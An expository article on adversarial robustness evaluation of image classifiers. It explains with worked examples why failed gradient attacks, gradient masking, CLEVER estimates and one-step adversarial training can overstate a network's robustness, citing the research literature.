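# Why the failure of local gradient attacks does not establish worst-case adversarial robustness

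## What a failed attack shows and what it leaves open

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label, such as "three" or "seven". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which can label ordinary pictures almost perfectly yet err when somebody shifts each pixel by an amount too small to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. A classifier is robust at a given picture, for changes up to a given size, if no change of that size or smaller makes it err.

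People mostly test a classifier's robustness by attacking it. They take a test picture and search for a small change that makes the network misclassify it, usually using the gradient to guide the search. The gradient gives, for each pixel, how fast some output of the network rises or falls as that pixel changes. Finding an adversarial example proves that the classifier is not robust at that picture, since anyone can run the network on the altered picture and check the error. If the search fails, either there was no adversarial example to find or the search missed it.

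The second explanation has often been the right one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses without proofs that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven appeared robust because their gradients misled attacks. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partially.

### The claim and the test

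A network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest score. The *margin* m(x) at an input x is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The classifier is correct exactly when the margin is positive. The *perturbation ball* of radius ε is the set of inputs within distance ε of the original input. Distance here nearly always means the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, so the ball is a box in which each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. The *boundary distance* is the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class.

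Robustness at radius ε is then the claim that m(x′) > 0 for every x′ in the ball, or equivalently, that the boundary distance exceeds ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives both versions, as the worst loss within the ball and as the smallest distance to an error, each averaged over the data.

Worst-case robustness is a claim about every allowed perturbation, and an attack tests only a tiny fraction of them. If each pixel in a 28 by 28 image can only go up by ε, go down by ε, or stay the same, there are already about 10³⁷⁴ possible images. An attack tries a few thousand of them, perhaps a few million. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because it requires that no attack works. They also show how little random testing helps. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding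 a failure. An attack does much better because it searches for failures, but it still checks only a sample of the possible images.

### Two gradient attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It starts from the loss L, the number that training pushes down and that is high when the network favors a wrong class. Near x, replace L by the flat surface with the same slopes. A flat surface over a box is highest at a corner, so the best move is to push each pixel the full distance ε in whichever direction its slope goes up:

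x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

FGSM computes one gradient and takes one step, treating the model's score as linear in the pixels. That assumption is exact for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. The step lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and no other change in the ball lowers it further. A failed FGSM attack on this kind of model therefore proves robustness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell threes from sevens. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary pictures and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25 (pixels run from 0 to 1), and 99% is the true worst case for that ε.

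Neural networks bend, and for them the one-step method is only a guess. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that its inventors built it for speed and never meant it to find the smallest change. The standard stronger attack is projected gradient descent, PGD, which takes many short steps and recomputes the slopes after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) ]

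α is the step size, and Π moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start PGD from a uniformly random point in the ball and restart it from new random points. FGSM and PGD are both first-order attacks, which use only the values and slopes of the loss at the points they visit. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other first-order attack would do much better than PGD, an assumption discussed in its own section below.

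### A network with one input

A network small enough to check by hand already shows how such an attack can fail. It has a single input, and its margin is

m(x) = 1 + x − 7·ReLU(x − 0.2)

where ReLU(z), the commonest building block of neural networks, equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The original input is x = 0, where the margin is 1.

The ReLU outputs zero up to x = 0.2, so the margin rises with slope 1. Beyond 0.2 the ReLU is active, so the slope becomes 1 − 7 = −6 and the margin falls from 1.2 to zero at x = 0.4. To the left of x = 0, the margin falls more slowly and reaches zero only at x = −1. The nearest boundary is therefore 0.4 to the right of x = 0.

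An attack starts from x = 0 with ε = 0.5. The slope of the margin there is +1, so moving left reduces the margin. FGSM jumps to −0.5. PGD gets to the same place in small steps, and the slope is +1 at each one, so it never reverses direction. The margin at −0.5 is still 0.5, so the attack has failed. But x = 0.45 is also inside the ball, and the margin there is −0.3.

The gradient in this example is the exact slope at x = 0, and it stays exact up to 0.2. But it describes only an infinitesimal neighborhood of one point, and the kink lies outside that neighborhood. Extrapolating from the slope would put the boundary at distance 1.0, two and a half times the true distance.

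### Bounds from above and from below

The same attack succeeds in a larger ball, say ε = 1.2, where it moves left past −1 and finds an error. This shows that the boundary distance is at most 1.0. Any adversarial example gives an upper bound on that distance, regardless of how it was found.

A lower bound takes a proof. Carlini and Wagner describe these as the two ways to evaluate a network, and note that the proofs are much harder to carry out in practice, while attacks that fail often may leave an upper bound too loose to use. The simplest proof method is interval arithmetic. Instead of pushing one input through the network, push the whole ball through, and at each stage keep only the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write the rule for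 a layer with weights W and offsets b in terms of an interval's center μ and half-width r:

new center = Wμ + b,  new half-width = |W|r

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends of the interval.

On the one-input network with radius 0.25, x lies between −0.25 and 0.25, so 1 + x is at least 0.75 and the ReLU's output is at most 0.05. The margin is therefore at least 0.75 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.40. This lower bound is positive and holds for every point in the ball, including those nobody tried. For a radius r above 0.2, the same steps give a lower bound of 2.4 − 8r, which is positive when r is below 0.3. Interval arithmetic thus proves the network safe for every radius below 0.3 but is inconclusive for radii of 0.3 or more.

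The calculation stops at 0.3, although the true value is 0.4, because it adds the worst value of 1 + x, which occurs at the left end of the interval, to the worst value of the ReLU term, which occurs at the right end. No single input is in both places. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) attributes the large errors of naive interval analysis to this neglect of how quantities depend on a shared input. Splitting the ball into pieces and bounding each one separately reduces the error. For r = 0.35, the lower bound over the whole interval is −0.4. Halving the interval, then halving its right half, gives three pieces with lower bounds of 0.65, 1 and 0.125. All three are positive, so the proof succeeds. The verifier ReluVal, from *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), similarly refines intervals repeatedly, and it also tracks dependencies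 more precisely.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) distinguishes between incomplete and complete verifiers. An incomplete verifier certifies some robust inputs and leaves the rest undecided, while a complete one, given enough time, returns either an adversarial example or a proof of robustness for every input. The paper's own verifier is complete and uses mixed integer programming.

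Put the attack from x = 0 next to plain interval arithmetic at four radii:

| Radius | PGD from x = 0 | Interval arithmetic | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | finds nothing | proves safety | robust |
| 0.35 | finds nothing | undecided | robust |
| 0.50 | finds nothing | undecided | not robust |
| 1.20 | finds an error | undecided | not robust |

At 0.35 and at 0.50, an evaluator gets the same two results, a failed attack and an undecided proof, even though the true answers differ. A failed attack gives no upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because it found no such example, and no lower bound, because it left most of the ball unexamined. Similarly, an "undecided" proof result at 0.35 is not evidence that the network is weak there. After running both methods, the evaluator in this example knows only that the true distance lies between 0.3 and 1.0.

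In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found that the exact minimum distances on small real networks were two to three times the certified lower bounds, which gives a sense of how wide the lower part of such an interval can be. Carlini and colleagues stress that a certificate holds only for the particular inputs that were checked, so each new input needs its own.

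### Where the attack starts

In the one-input example, PGD succeeds 30% of the time if it starts at a uniformly random point in the ball from −0.5 to 0.5 instead of always at x = 0. If the starting point is left of 0.2, PGD moves left and fails as before. If it is right of 0.2, the slope is −6, so PGD moves right, soon passes 0.4 and succeeds. The successful starting points lie between 0.2 and 0.5, which is 30% of the ball. Taking smaller steps or more of them would not change this rate, because both slopes lead away from 0.2 and no run crosses it.

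That stretch is the *basin of attraction* of the adversarial examples, the set of starting points from which the attack reaches them. Tjeng and colleagues state the general rule that PGD succeeds if and only if it starts in the basin of some adversarial example, so the chance that one random start succeeds is the fraction of the ball that the basins cover. If they cover 30% of the ball, restarts work well, because ten random starts all fail only 2.8% of the time.

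But 30% is a comfortable figure for a network with one input, and real networks have hundreds or thousands. Give the example d inputs by taking d copies of the margin, one per input, and keeping the largest:

M(x₁, …, x_d) = max( m(x₁), …, m(x_d) )

This is still an ordinary network, because a maximum is a standard layer. It errs only when all d copies are zero or below. The smallest change that achieves this moves every input to 0.4, so the L∞ distance to the boundary is still 0.4.

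The slope of a maximum is the slope of whichever copy is currently largest, so PGD moves one input at a time, pushing each down the side of the hill where it started. An input that starts to the left of 0.2 ends at −0.5, where its copy of the margin is 0.5, so the maximum stays at 0.5 or more. The attack therefore succeeds only if all d inputs start to the right of 0.2, which happens with probability 0.3ᵈ.

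For d = 10 that is about 6 in a million. An evaluator who runs 1,000 restarts, which is more than usual, has a 0.6% chance of finding the error. An even chance would need about 117,000 restarts. At d = 20, a single start has about a 3.5 in 100 billion chance of succeeding.

The gradient does help here. In the ten-input network, every input has to lie between 0.4 and 0.5 for an example to be adversarial, so adversarial examples fill only one part in ten billion of the ball. PGD's basin is about 59,000 times larger. An attack can therefore be tens of thousands of times more likely to succeed than random guessing and still, for practical purposes, never succeed. The bound from interval arithmetic, by contrast, doesn't get looser as d grows. The lower bound of a maximum is the largest of the lower bounds, and all the copies have the same one, so the certificate stays at 0.3 whether there is one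 input or a thousand.

A constructed example shows only that a gradient attack can miss an adversarial example, but this also happens in trained networks. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an eight that a small convolutional network still labels correctly after a PGD attack with 200 steps and 10 restarts at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search of the same ball finds a version that the network labels "two".

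On the ten-input network, 1,000 failed restarts are hardly evidence of robustness, because the result is almost equally likely whether or not a network is robust. All 1,000 would certainly fail on a robust network, and they all fail 99.4% of the time on this one, which is not robust. On the one-input network, just ten failures would have been fairly strong evidence, because a vulnerable network of that kind produces them only 2.8% of the time. The failures look the same in both cases, but the basins differ in size, and an evaluator whose attack has never succeeded has no measurement of that size. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) suggest that it is better to ask whether the attack would have found adversarial examples if the network had them.

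### Gradient masking and obscurity

A network shows *gradient masking* when its gradients don't help find adversarial examples that exist. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, explains this with a diagram of a data point, an arrow for the gradient and a line for the decision boundary. Making the network more robust moves the line away from the point, while masking only turns the arrow. Gomes also treats masking as a matter of degree, which fits the example above, where the gradients are useful from 30% of starting points with one input and from almost none with ten.

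Gradient masking can come from a design choice, such as a processing step that has no slope, or from training alone. Either way, as Carlini and colleagues put it, the failure of gradient attacks "does not mean that the space of adversarial perturbations decreased".

Athalye and colleagues list warning signs that an attack may have failed for reasons other than the model's robustness. These include attacks without gradients beating attacks with them, random sampling finding errors that gradient attacks miss, and an attack with no limit on the size of the change still failing on some inputs. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues turn a similar list into six automatic checks, some of which catch mistakes in the evaluation itself. For instance, they found that the PGD code in the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the last point it visited, even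 when an earlier point on the path had been an adversarial example.

These tests are worth running, and a warning from any of them is a good reason to distrust a robustness figure. Silence is worth much less. Run the six checks on the ten-input network:

- The gradient exists and is not zero.
- The loss barely changes in a tiny neighborhood of the input, so the gradient is not noise.
- No run passes through an error and then discards it.
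- With enough steps, the attack has converged.
- The attack works on the network itself and not on a stand-in.
- With no size limit it always succeeds, because every input eventually passes either −1 or 0.4.

All six checks pass, but the adversarial example is still there at distance 0.4. Pintor and colleagues warn of this, and compare their checks to software testing, which removes known kinds of bugs without showing that none remain.

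The comparison with gradient-free attacks has a similar gap. One such attack, SPSA, estimates slopes by comparing the network's output at two points on opposite sides of the current input. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), a study of an older family of classifiers, ran SPSA beside PGD, found SPSA weaker on all but one type of model, and concluded that the others do not mask their gradients. That inference seems too strong to me as a general rule, and the one-input network shows why.

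The study placed SPSA's two points at most 0.001 from the current one, so at x = 0 SPSA measures the same slope of +1 that PGD uses and also moves left. The comparison would reach past the hill and send the search right only if the points were more than 0.28 away on either side. A gradient-free attack cannot expose this kind of failure if it uses only the same local information as the gradient.

Uesato and colleagues give the gap between appearance and truth a name and a formula. The true adversarial risk L is the average, over the data, of the worst loss anywhere in the ball. The measured risk L̂ is the average loss at the points that a particular attack f returns. The network's *obscurity* to that attack is the difference:

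Obscurity(f) = L − L̂(f)

Obscurity is never negative, because no attack can find a point worse than the worst one. If the loss counts errors, obscurity equals *accuracy under attack* minus *robust accuracy*. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example. Accuracy under attack is the share still classified correctly after a particular attack, so it can never be lower than robust accuracy. *Certified accuracy*, the share for which somebody has proved the network correct over the whole ball, is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

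Obscurity depends on both the network and the attack. For the ten-input network at ε = 0.5, the true risk is 1 because an adversarial example exists, but the risk that PGD measures from one random start is about 0.000006. The network's obscurity to this attack is therefore almost as large as it can be. An attack that first tried the corner of the ball where every input equals 0.5 would immediately find a margin of −0.6, so the same network has no obscurity to that attack.

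On real networks the true risk is usually unknown, so Uesato and colleagues substituted the result of a stronger attack. One defense, which cleans up each picture before classifying it, had kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against adversarial examples made for the undefended network. When they ran PGD on the cleaner and the classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%, an obscurity of 75 percentage points. By contrast, a network trained on PGD's own adversarial examples scored 47% against a gradient attack and 51% against SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. This result is encouraging, but Uesato and colleagues call it far from conclusive. A stronger attack can also miss adversarial examples, so it gives only a lower bound on obscurity, and the true obscurity could be much larger even if that bound is near zero.

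## Gradients that vanish close to a decision boundary: a staircase function and ballot classifiers

In the one-input network of the previous section, the gradient was correct but pointed away from the nearest error. A gradient can also be zero, which leaves a gradient attack with no direction to follow. A designer can cause this on purpose, but it also happens by accident when a network is so confident that the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

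### A staircase in front of a fragile network

Take a network with one input and margin g(x) = 1 − 20x. The original input is x = 0, the boundary lies at 0.05, and the slope is −20 everywhere, so any gradient attack walks straight to an error. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how to hide this kind of weakness by putting a staircase in front of the network:

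f(x) = g(h(x)),  h(x) = ceil(cx)/c

Here ceil rounds up to a whole number, so h rounds x up to the next multiple of 1/c. With c = 255, this changes x by less than 0.004. The combined network f errs once h(x) reaches 13/255, which happens just above x = 12/255, or 0.047. The boundary has moved from 0.05 to 0.047, which makes the network slightly less robust.

But the slope of f is zero everywhere except at the jumps, which have zero width, so PGD never leaves its starting point. With random restarts, it amounts to random guessing. On ordinary 8-bit images, f and g always give the same answer, because the pixel values are already multiples of 1/255 and pass through h unchanged. Every 8-bit adversarial example for g therefore also fools f.

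### The CLEVER score

Goodfellow's target was CLEVER, a robustness score that doesn't rely on an attack. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It rests on a simple theorem. If the margin at the original input is g(x₀), and the margin never changes faster than L per unit of distance inside a ball of radius R, then the distance to the boundary is at least

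min( g(x₀)/L, R )

L is the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope anywhere in the ball. With the true L, this is a proof. Finding the true L is hard for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it:

1. Draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points from the ball, and compute the size of the gradient at each point.
2. Keep the largest value from each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to those 500 maxima. This is a standard distribution for maxima that have a finite upper limit.
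4. Use the fitted upper limit as L.

Random sampling improves on following the slope from one point. On the one-input network of the previous section, with R = 0.5, 30% of random points have the steep slope of 6, so the score is about 1/6, or 0.17, safely below the true distance of 0.4. The score is the same for the ten-input version, where PGD almost never succeeds.

CLEVER also did reasonably well on small trained networks. In their work on certified bounds, Weng and colleagues compared several methods on a digit classifier with two layers of 20 units. Averaged over 100 images, the best proved lower bound was 0.032, CLEVER's estimate was 0.043, the exact distance to the nearest error was 0.078, and an attack found errors at 0.081.

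CLEVER fails on the staircase because nearly every sampled gradient is zero. The estimated L is therefore zero, so g(x₀)/L is infinite and the score rises to its cap R. The original experiments set R to 5, which is more than a hundred times the true distance for the network above.

The theorem requires a continuous function with a finite L, and a staircase has jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep straight ramp that takes up a fraction δ of the step. The function is then continuous with a maximum slope of 20/δ, so the theorem applies and gives a bound of δ/20, which shrinks toward zero as the ramps narrow. The sampled score rises instead, because samples are less likely to land on narrower ramps. If δ is one billionth, the chance that any of CLEVER's 512,000 samples lands on a ramp is about 0.05%. A picture with 784 pixels offers 784 times as many chances, but making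 the ramps 784 times narrower offsets this increase.

This is why Goodfellow insisted that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The largest slope in a sample can never exceed the true L, so dividing by it can only overstate the safe distance. Fitting a distribution corrects for this when steeper slopes nearby can be inferred from the sampled ones. They can't be inferred from a sample of zeros, and the good fit does not reveal the error.

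The CLEVER score was already too high for some images in the original experiments, which used no staircase function. On Inception-v3, a large photograph classifier, attacks found adversarial examples closer than the score for up to 25% of images, compared with at most 4% on two other large networks. Weng and colleagues noted that the Inception-v3 differences were fairly small, but the score still failed as a lower bound in those cases. An attack can reveal such a failure only where it succeeds.

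### What the reply settled

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, mainly using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues had used to break defenses. BPDA runs the network with the staircase in place but replaces it with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. Since h(x) is close to x, the simplest replacement is the identity function.

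They tested this on DenseNet, a 121-layer photograph classifier, with two kinds of processing that block gradients. One cut each color from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. Neither produced the false robustness. For attacks aimed at a random wrong class, the average score was 0.356 without processing, 0.262 with fewer bits and 0.278 with JPEG.

Athalye and colleagues had reached a similar result by attacking a staircase-like defense that other researchers had actually proposed. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its proposers had measured 50% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs. Against BPDA, the encoding alone gave no measurable improvement over an ordinary network.

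So the reply deals with a staircase that the evaluator knows about and can replace. Goodfellow had already conceded that, but objected that a user who gets a good score cannot tell whether some unnoticed part of the network has hidden the gradients. BPDA doesn't help with that problem, and it also needs a good substitute for the part it replaces. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, a 2020 defense paper, proposes processing steps for which h(x) is deliberately not close to x, though it grants that an attacker might find another approximation.

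BPDA does not turn the score into a bound either. On the example network, it restores the slope of 20 and gives a score of 0.05, which is more than the true distance of 0.047 with the staircase. The error is worse with a coarser staircase. If c = 10, even the smallest increase above x = 0 is rounded up to 0.1, where the margin is −1, so the boundary distance is zero while the score is still 0.05. The score measures the fragile network without its staircase, which is often what an evaluator wants to know, but it proves nothing about the combined network. The survey *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) still classes CLEVER as a method that often gives tight estimates but no formal certificates.

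Goodfellow's last argument was that computers store every number with finitely many digits, so strictly speaking every computed function moves in jumps. Weng and colleagues answered that CLEVER gets its slopes by backpropagation, which applies the rules of calculus layer by layer and doesn't compare rounded outputs, so it should work "unless backpropagation fails". Many attacks use the network's probabilities, but Weng and colleagues used the raw scores from which those are computed, which avoids a common cause of such failures.

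### Networks that read ballots

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports vanishing gradients in networks with no defense. It examines whether a dishonest ballot printer could add faint noise to an empty bubble so that a vote-counting machine would read it as filled. The images are only 40 by 50 pixels and fall into two classes, mark and blank.

The ballot classifiers were of six kinds, all trained in the usual way: a linear model with 2,001 parameters, three convolutional networks (ResNet-20, VGG-16 and a small one called SimpleCNN) and two vision transformers (CaiT and Twins). One version of each was trained on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, and another on those plus about 424,000 artificial borderline marks. On clear bubbles, all the neural networks were at least 99.9% accurate.

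Then they ran PGD from 500 marks and 500 blanks. On the ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 pictures. On the matching SimpleCNN, it was zero for all 500 marks and none of the blanks. On the linear model, it was never zero.

The cause lies in the last step of the calculation. A network's raw scores pass through the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability p. With two classes and margin m, these reduce to

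p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ),  L = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

and the gradient of the loss is

∇L = −(1 − p)∇m

The gradient ∇m gives the direction toward the boundary. It is multiplied by 1 − p, the probability of the wrong class, which is about e⁻ᵐ for large m. PGD uses only the sign of each slope, so in exact arithmetic a tiny factor would not affect its steps. But 32-bit arithmetic keeps full precision only down to about 10⁻³⁸, and the factor falls below that once the margin exceeds about 87.

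Mahmood and colleagues examined two similar-looking marks using a ResNet-20. The first had raw scores of 49.2 and −48.6, and the second had 18.5 and −18.1. The table also includes two smaller margins for comparison.

| Margin | Factor with cross-entropy | Factor with the margin as the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 1 |
| 36.6 (second mark) | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 |
| 97.8 (first mark) | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, rounded to 0 | 1 |

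Once the factor is zero, backpropagation multiplies every earlier layer's slopes by zero too. The last column shows the remedy, which is for the attack to try to lower the margin itself, a difference of raw scores. The margin's gradient is ∇m, which contains no exponential however confident the network is.

### What changed with the loss

Mahmood and colleagues attacked every network with both losses, using APGD, a version of PGD that sets its step sizes automatically. APGD is also part of AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks. For four of the convolutional networks, the results depended strongly on which loss the attack used.

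| Network and training data | Attack loss | ε = 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, with borderline marks | cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles only | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | margin | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN, with borderline marks | cross-entropy | 100% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
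| | margin | 100% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, with borderline marks | cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | margin | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are accuracy under attack, and some of those for cross-entropy are too high to be true robust accuracy. At ε = 255/255, an attacker can replace the whole picture, for instance by turning an empty bubble into a filled one, so true robust accuracy must be zero. One ResNet-20 still scored 100% under cross-entropy.

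The first row is stranger because accuracy rises from 16.8% to 64.7% as ε grows. True robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, since every adversarial example available at 4/255 is also available at 16/255. VGG-16's accuracy also rises, from 0% at 64/255 to 45.3% at a larger ε. Mahmood and colleagues attribute this to the unreliable gradients. Step size probably contributes too. APGD's first step is twice ε, so a larger ε moves the search further, possibly to a region where the gradient is zero.

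The repaired attack did not always find a weakness where the gradients were zero. The ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles had no usable gradient at any of the 1,000 starting pictures, but the repaired attack still found no adversarial examples at 8/255 and almost none at 16/255. That network may be robust to small changes, or the margin loss may also have missed adversarial examples. For CaiT and the linear model, the choice of loss made almost no difference.

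### Ordinary networks and defended ones

Confidence has little to do with robustness, because a designer can change one without changing the other. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by 1,000 makes every margin between scores 1,000 times larger but doesn't change any decision or move the boundary. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) took a defended CIFAR-10 network whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel and made PGD effective again just by dividing the scores by a constant.

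Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this defense, known as neural level sets, in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. Its accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack was 79.1% when the attack used cross-entropy and 40.1% when it used the margin loss. This was an extreme case; for most of the other CIFAR-10 defenses they tested, switching the loss changed accuracy by between one and three percentage points.

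The margin loss isn't always stronger than cross-entropy, and Yu and colleagues found it slightly weaker on all five of their networks for handwritten digits. It also depends on the scale of the scores, so extreme rescaling could in principle hide its gradient too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, which cancels any rescaling. On 43 defended networks, the best fixed-step PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy, 50.4% with the margin and 50.5% with their ratio. The ratio was the safer choice because the margin loss was up to 21 points worse on a single network and never more than 5 points better. Ballot classifiers have only two classes, so there is no third score, and Mahmood and colleagues had to drop the division.

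Lee and Chandrakasan reported gradient masking in undefended classifiers before Mahmood and colleagues, who believed they were the first to see it. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) identifies three reasons why attacks failed on conventionally trained image classifiers that were not robust.

A loss close to zero causes the same numerical problem here as in the ballot networks. The remedy was to aim the attack at the second most likely class, which makes the loss large again. On a small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 4/255, this lowered accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%.

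A gradient describes the network with its current set of active ReLUs. In one FGSM attack at ε = 8/255, 7.7% of the ReLUs switched during the step, as did 20.6% of the max-pooling units, which pass on only the largest of several values, so the gradient no longer described the network at the end of the step. Replacing both kinds of unit with smoother functions, only when computing the gradient, usually changed PGD's results by about a percentage point or less. The effect was larger for FGSM, which takes one large step, and its result fell from 49.7% to 39.7% on one network.

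A PGD attack can fail because it takes too few steps. A network trained with an unusually strong penalty on large weights kept 7.1% accuracy after five PGD steps, compared with 0.12% for a network trained without the penalty. After 100 steps, the penalized network's accuracy was below 0.1% too.

These errors can distort comparisons between networks. A CIFAR-10 network 16 times wider than another appeared 10.1 points more robust under ordinary PGD. After Lee and Chandrakasan corrected for the first two problems, the advantage fell to 0.4 points. By contrast, the measured robustness of a network trained on PGD's own adversarial examples fell only from 65.6% to 64.8%, so these errors did not account for its robustness.

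Lee and Chandrakasan also tested one digit classifier whose exact robust accuracy was known to be 52.4% at ε = 0.4. Its measured accuracy was 55.0% under ordinary PGD and 54.1% under the corrected attack. The corrections therefore removed only about a third of the overestimate, and Lee and Chandrakasan could not explain the rest.

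## Networks trained against a one-step attack

In the staircase and ballot networks, attacks failed because the gradient was zero. Attacks can also fail when a network has large gradients that point them in the wrong direction. Adversarial training, a common defense, sometimes produces such networks. It uses attacks on the network throughout training to alter pictures, then trains the network on them.

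Ideally, each update would lower the highest loss anywhere in the perturbation ball. Nobody can compute that maximum for a large network, so trainers use the loss at whatever point an attack returns. PGD returns good points but is slow. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, needed 69 minutes to train a CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD, and 12 minutes against FGSM. With FGSM, training minimizes the average of

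L( x + ε · sign(∇L(x)) )

The weights affect this number through both the loss at the attacked point and the gradient used to choose that point.

### Two ways to lower the training loss

Suppose a network has one input x and margin 1 − 4x, the original input is x = 0, and ε = 0.5. The margin decreases as x increases, so FGSM moves x to 0.5, where the margin is −1 and the cross-entropy loss is 1.31. Training then changes the weights to lower that loss, and could produce either of the other two networks below.

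| Network | Margin | At x = 0 | At 0.2 | At 0.5 | Loss at the FGSM point | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 − 4x | 1 | 0.2 | −1 | 1.31 | 0.25 |
| Flattened | 1 − x | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| Bent | 1 − 10x + 20·ReLU(x − 0.2) | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.1 |

The flattened network is robust, with a margin of at least 0.5 over the whole ball. In the bent network, the margin drops to −1 at x = 0.2 and rises back to 2 at x = 0.5, and the network misclassifies every input from 0.1 to 0.3. FGSM steps past these inputs to a point where the margin is larger than at the original input. The bent network therefore has the lowest training loss of the three, even though it is less robust than the network before training.

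The slope at x = 0 is correct and ten times steeper than in the flattened network. PGD with short steps would follow it into the dip. FGSM would also reach the dip with ε = 0.2, although it fails with a larger ε.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) gave the first account of this problem. For a flexible enough network, the one-step objective has at least two very different global minima: one where no point in the ball has a high loss, and one, which the paper calls degenerate, where the loss is low at the FGSM point and high elsewhere. The example fits this description, since multiplying all the scores of either the flattened or the bent network by a large constant brings its training loss as close to zero as you like. You therefore can't tell from a low training loss which kind of network training has found.

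### Error rates on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues tested two large ImageNet classifiers, each in an ordinary version and one trained against a one-step attack. This attack resembles FGSM but moves toward the class with the lowest predicted probability. They used 10,000 test images and ε = 16/256. The random-start attack uses half of ε for a random step and the other half for a gradient step. For transferred attacks, they made adversarial examples on other networks and reported the most successful of 20 attacks.

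| Error rate | No attack | One step | Random start, one step | Two steps | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, trained against one step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% | 40.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained against one step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% | 34.5% |

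The one-step attack made it seem that training had almost removed Inception v3's weakness. Adding a random start, which requires no extra gradient computation, raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. This was higher than the two-step attack's error rate, so a first step in a random direction helped the attack more than a first step along the gradient at the original image. Transferred attacks also beat the one-step attack, without using the network's own gradients. Training lowered the error rate under every attack tested, but the one-step result greatly exaggerates the gain.

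The average gradient was larger after adversarial training (0.17 against 0.10), so vanishing gradients did not cause the one-step attack to fail. The gradient's direction had become less useful, as the cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The one-step perturbations were also weaker against another network, Inception v4. Its error rate was 39.2% on perturbations made using the ordinary Inception v3 and 31.1% on those made using the adversarially trained version.

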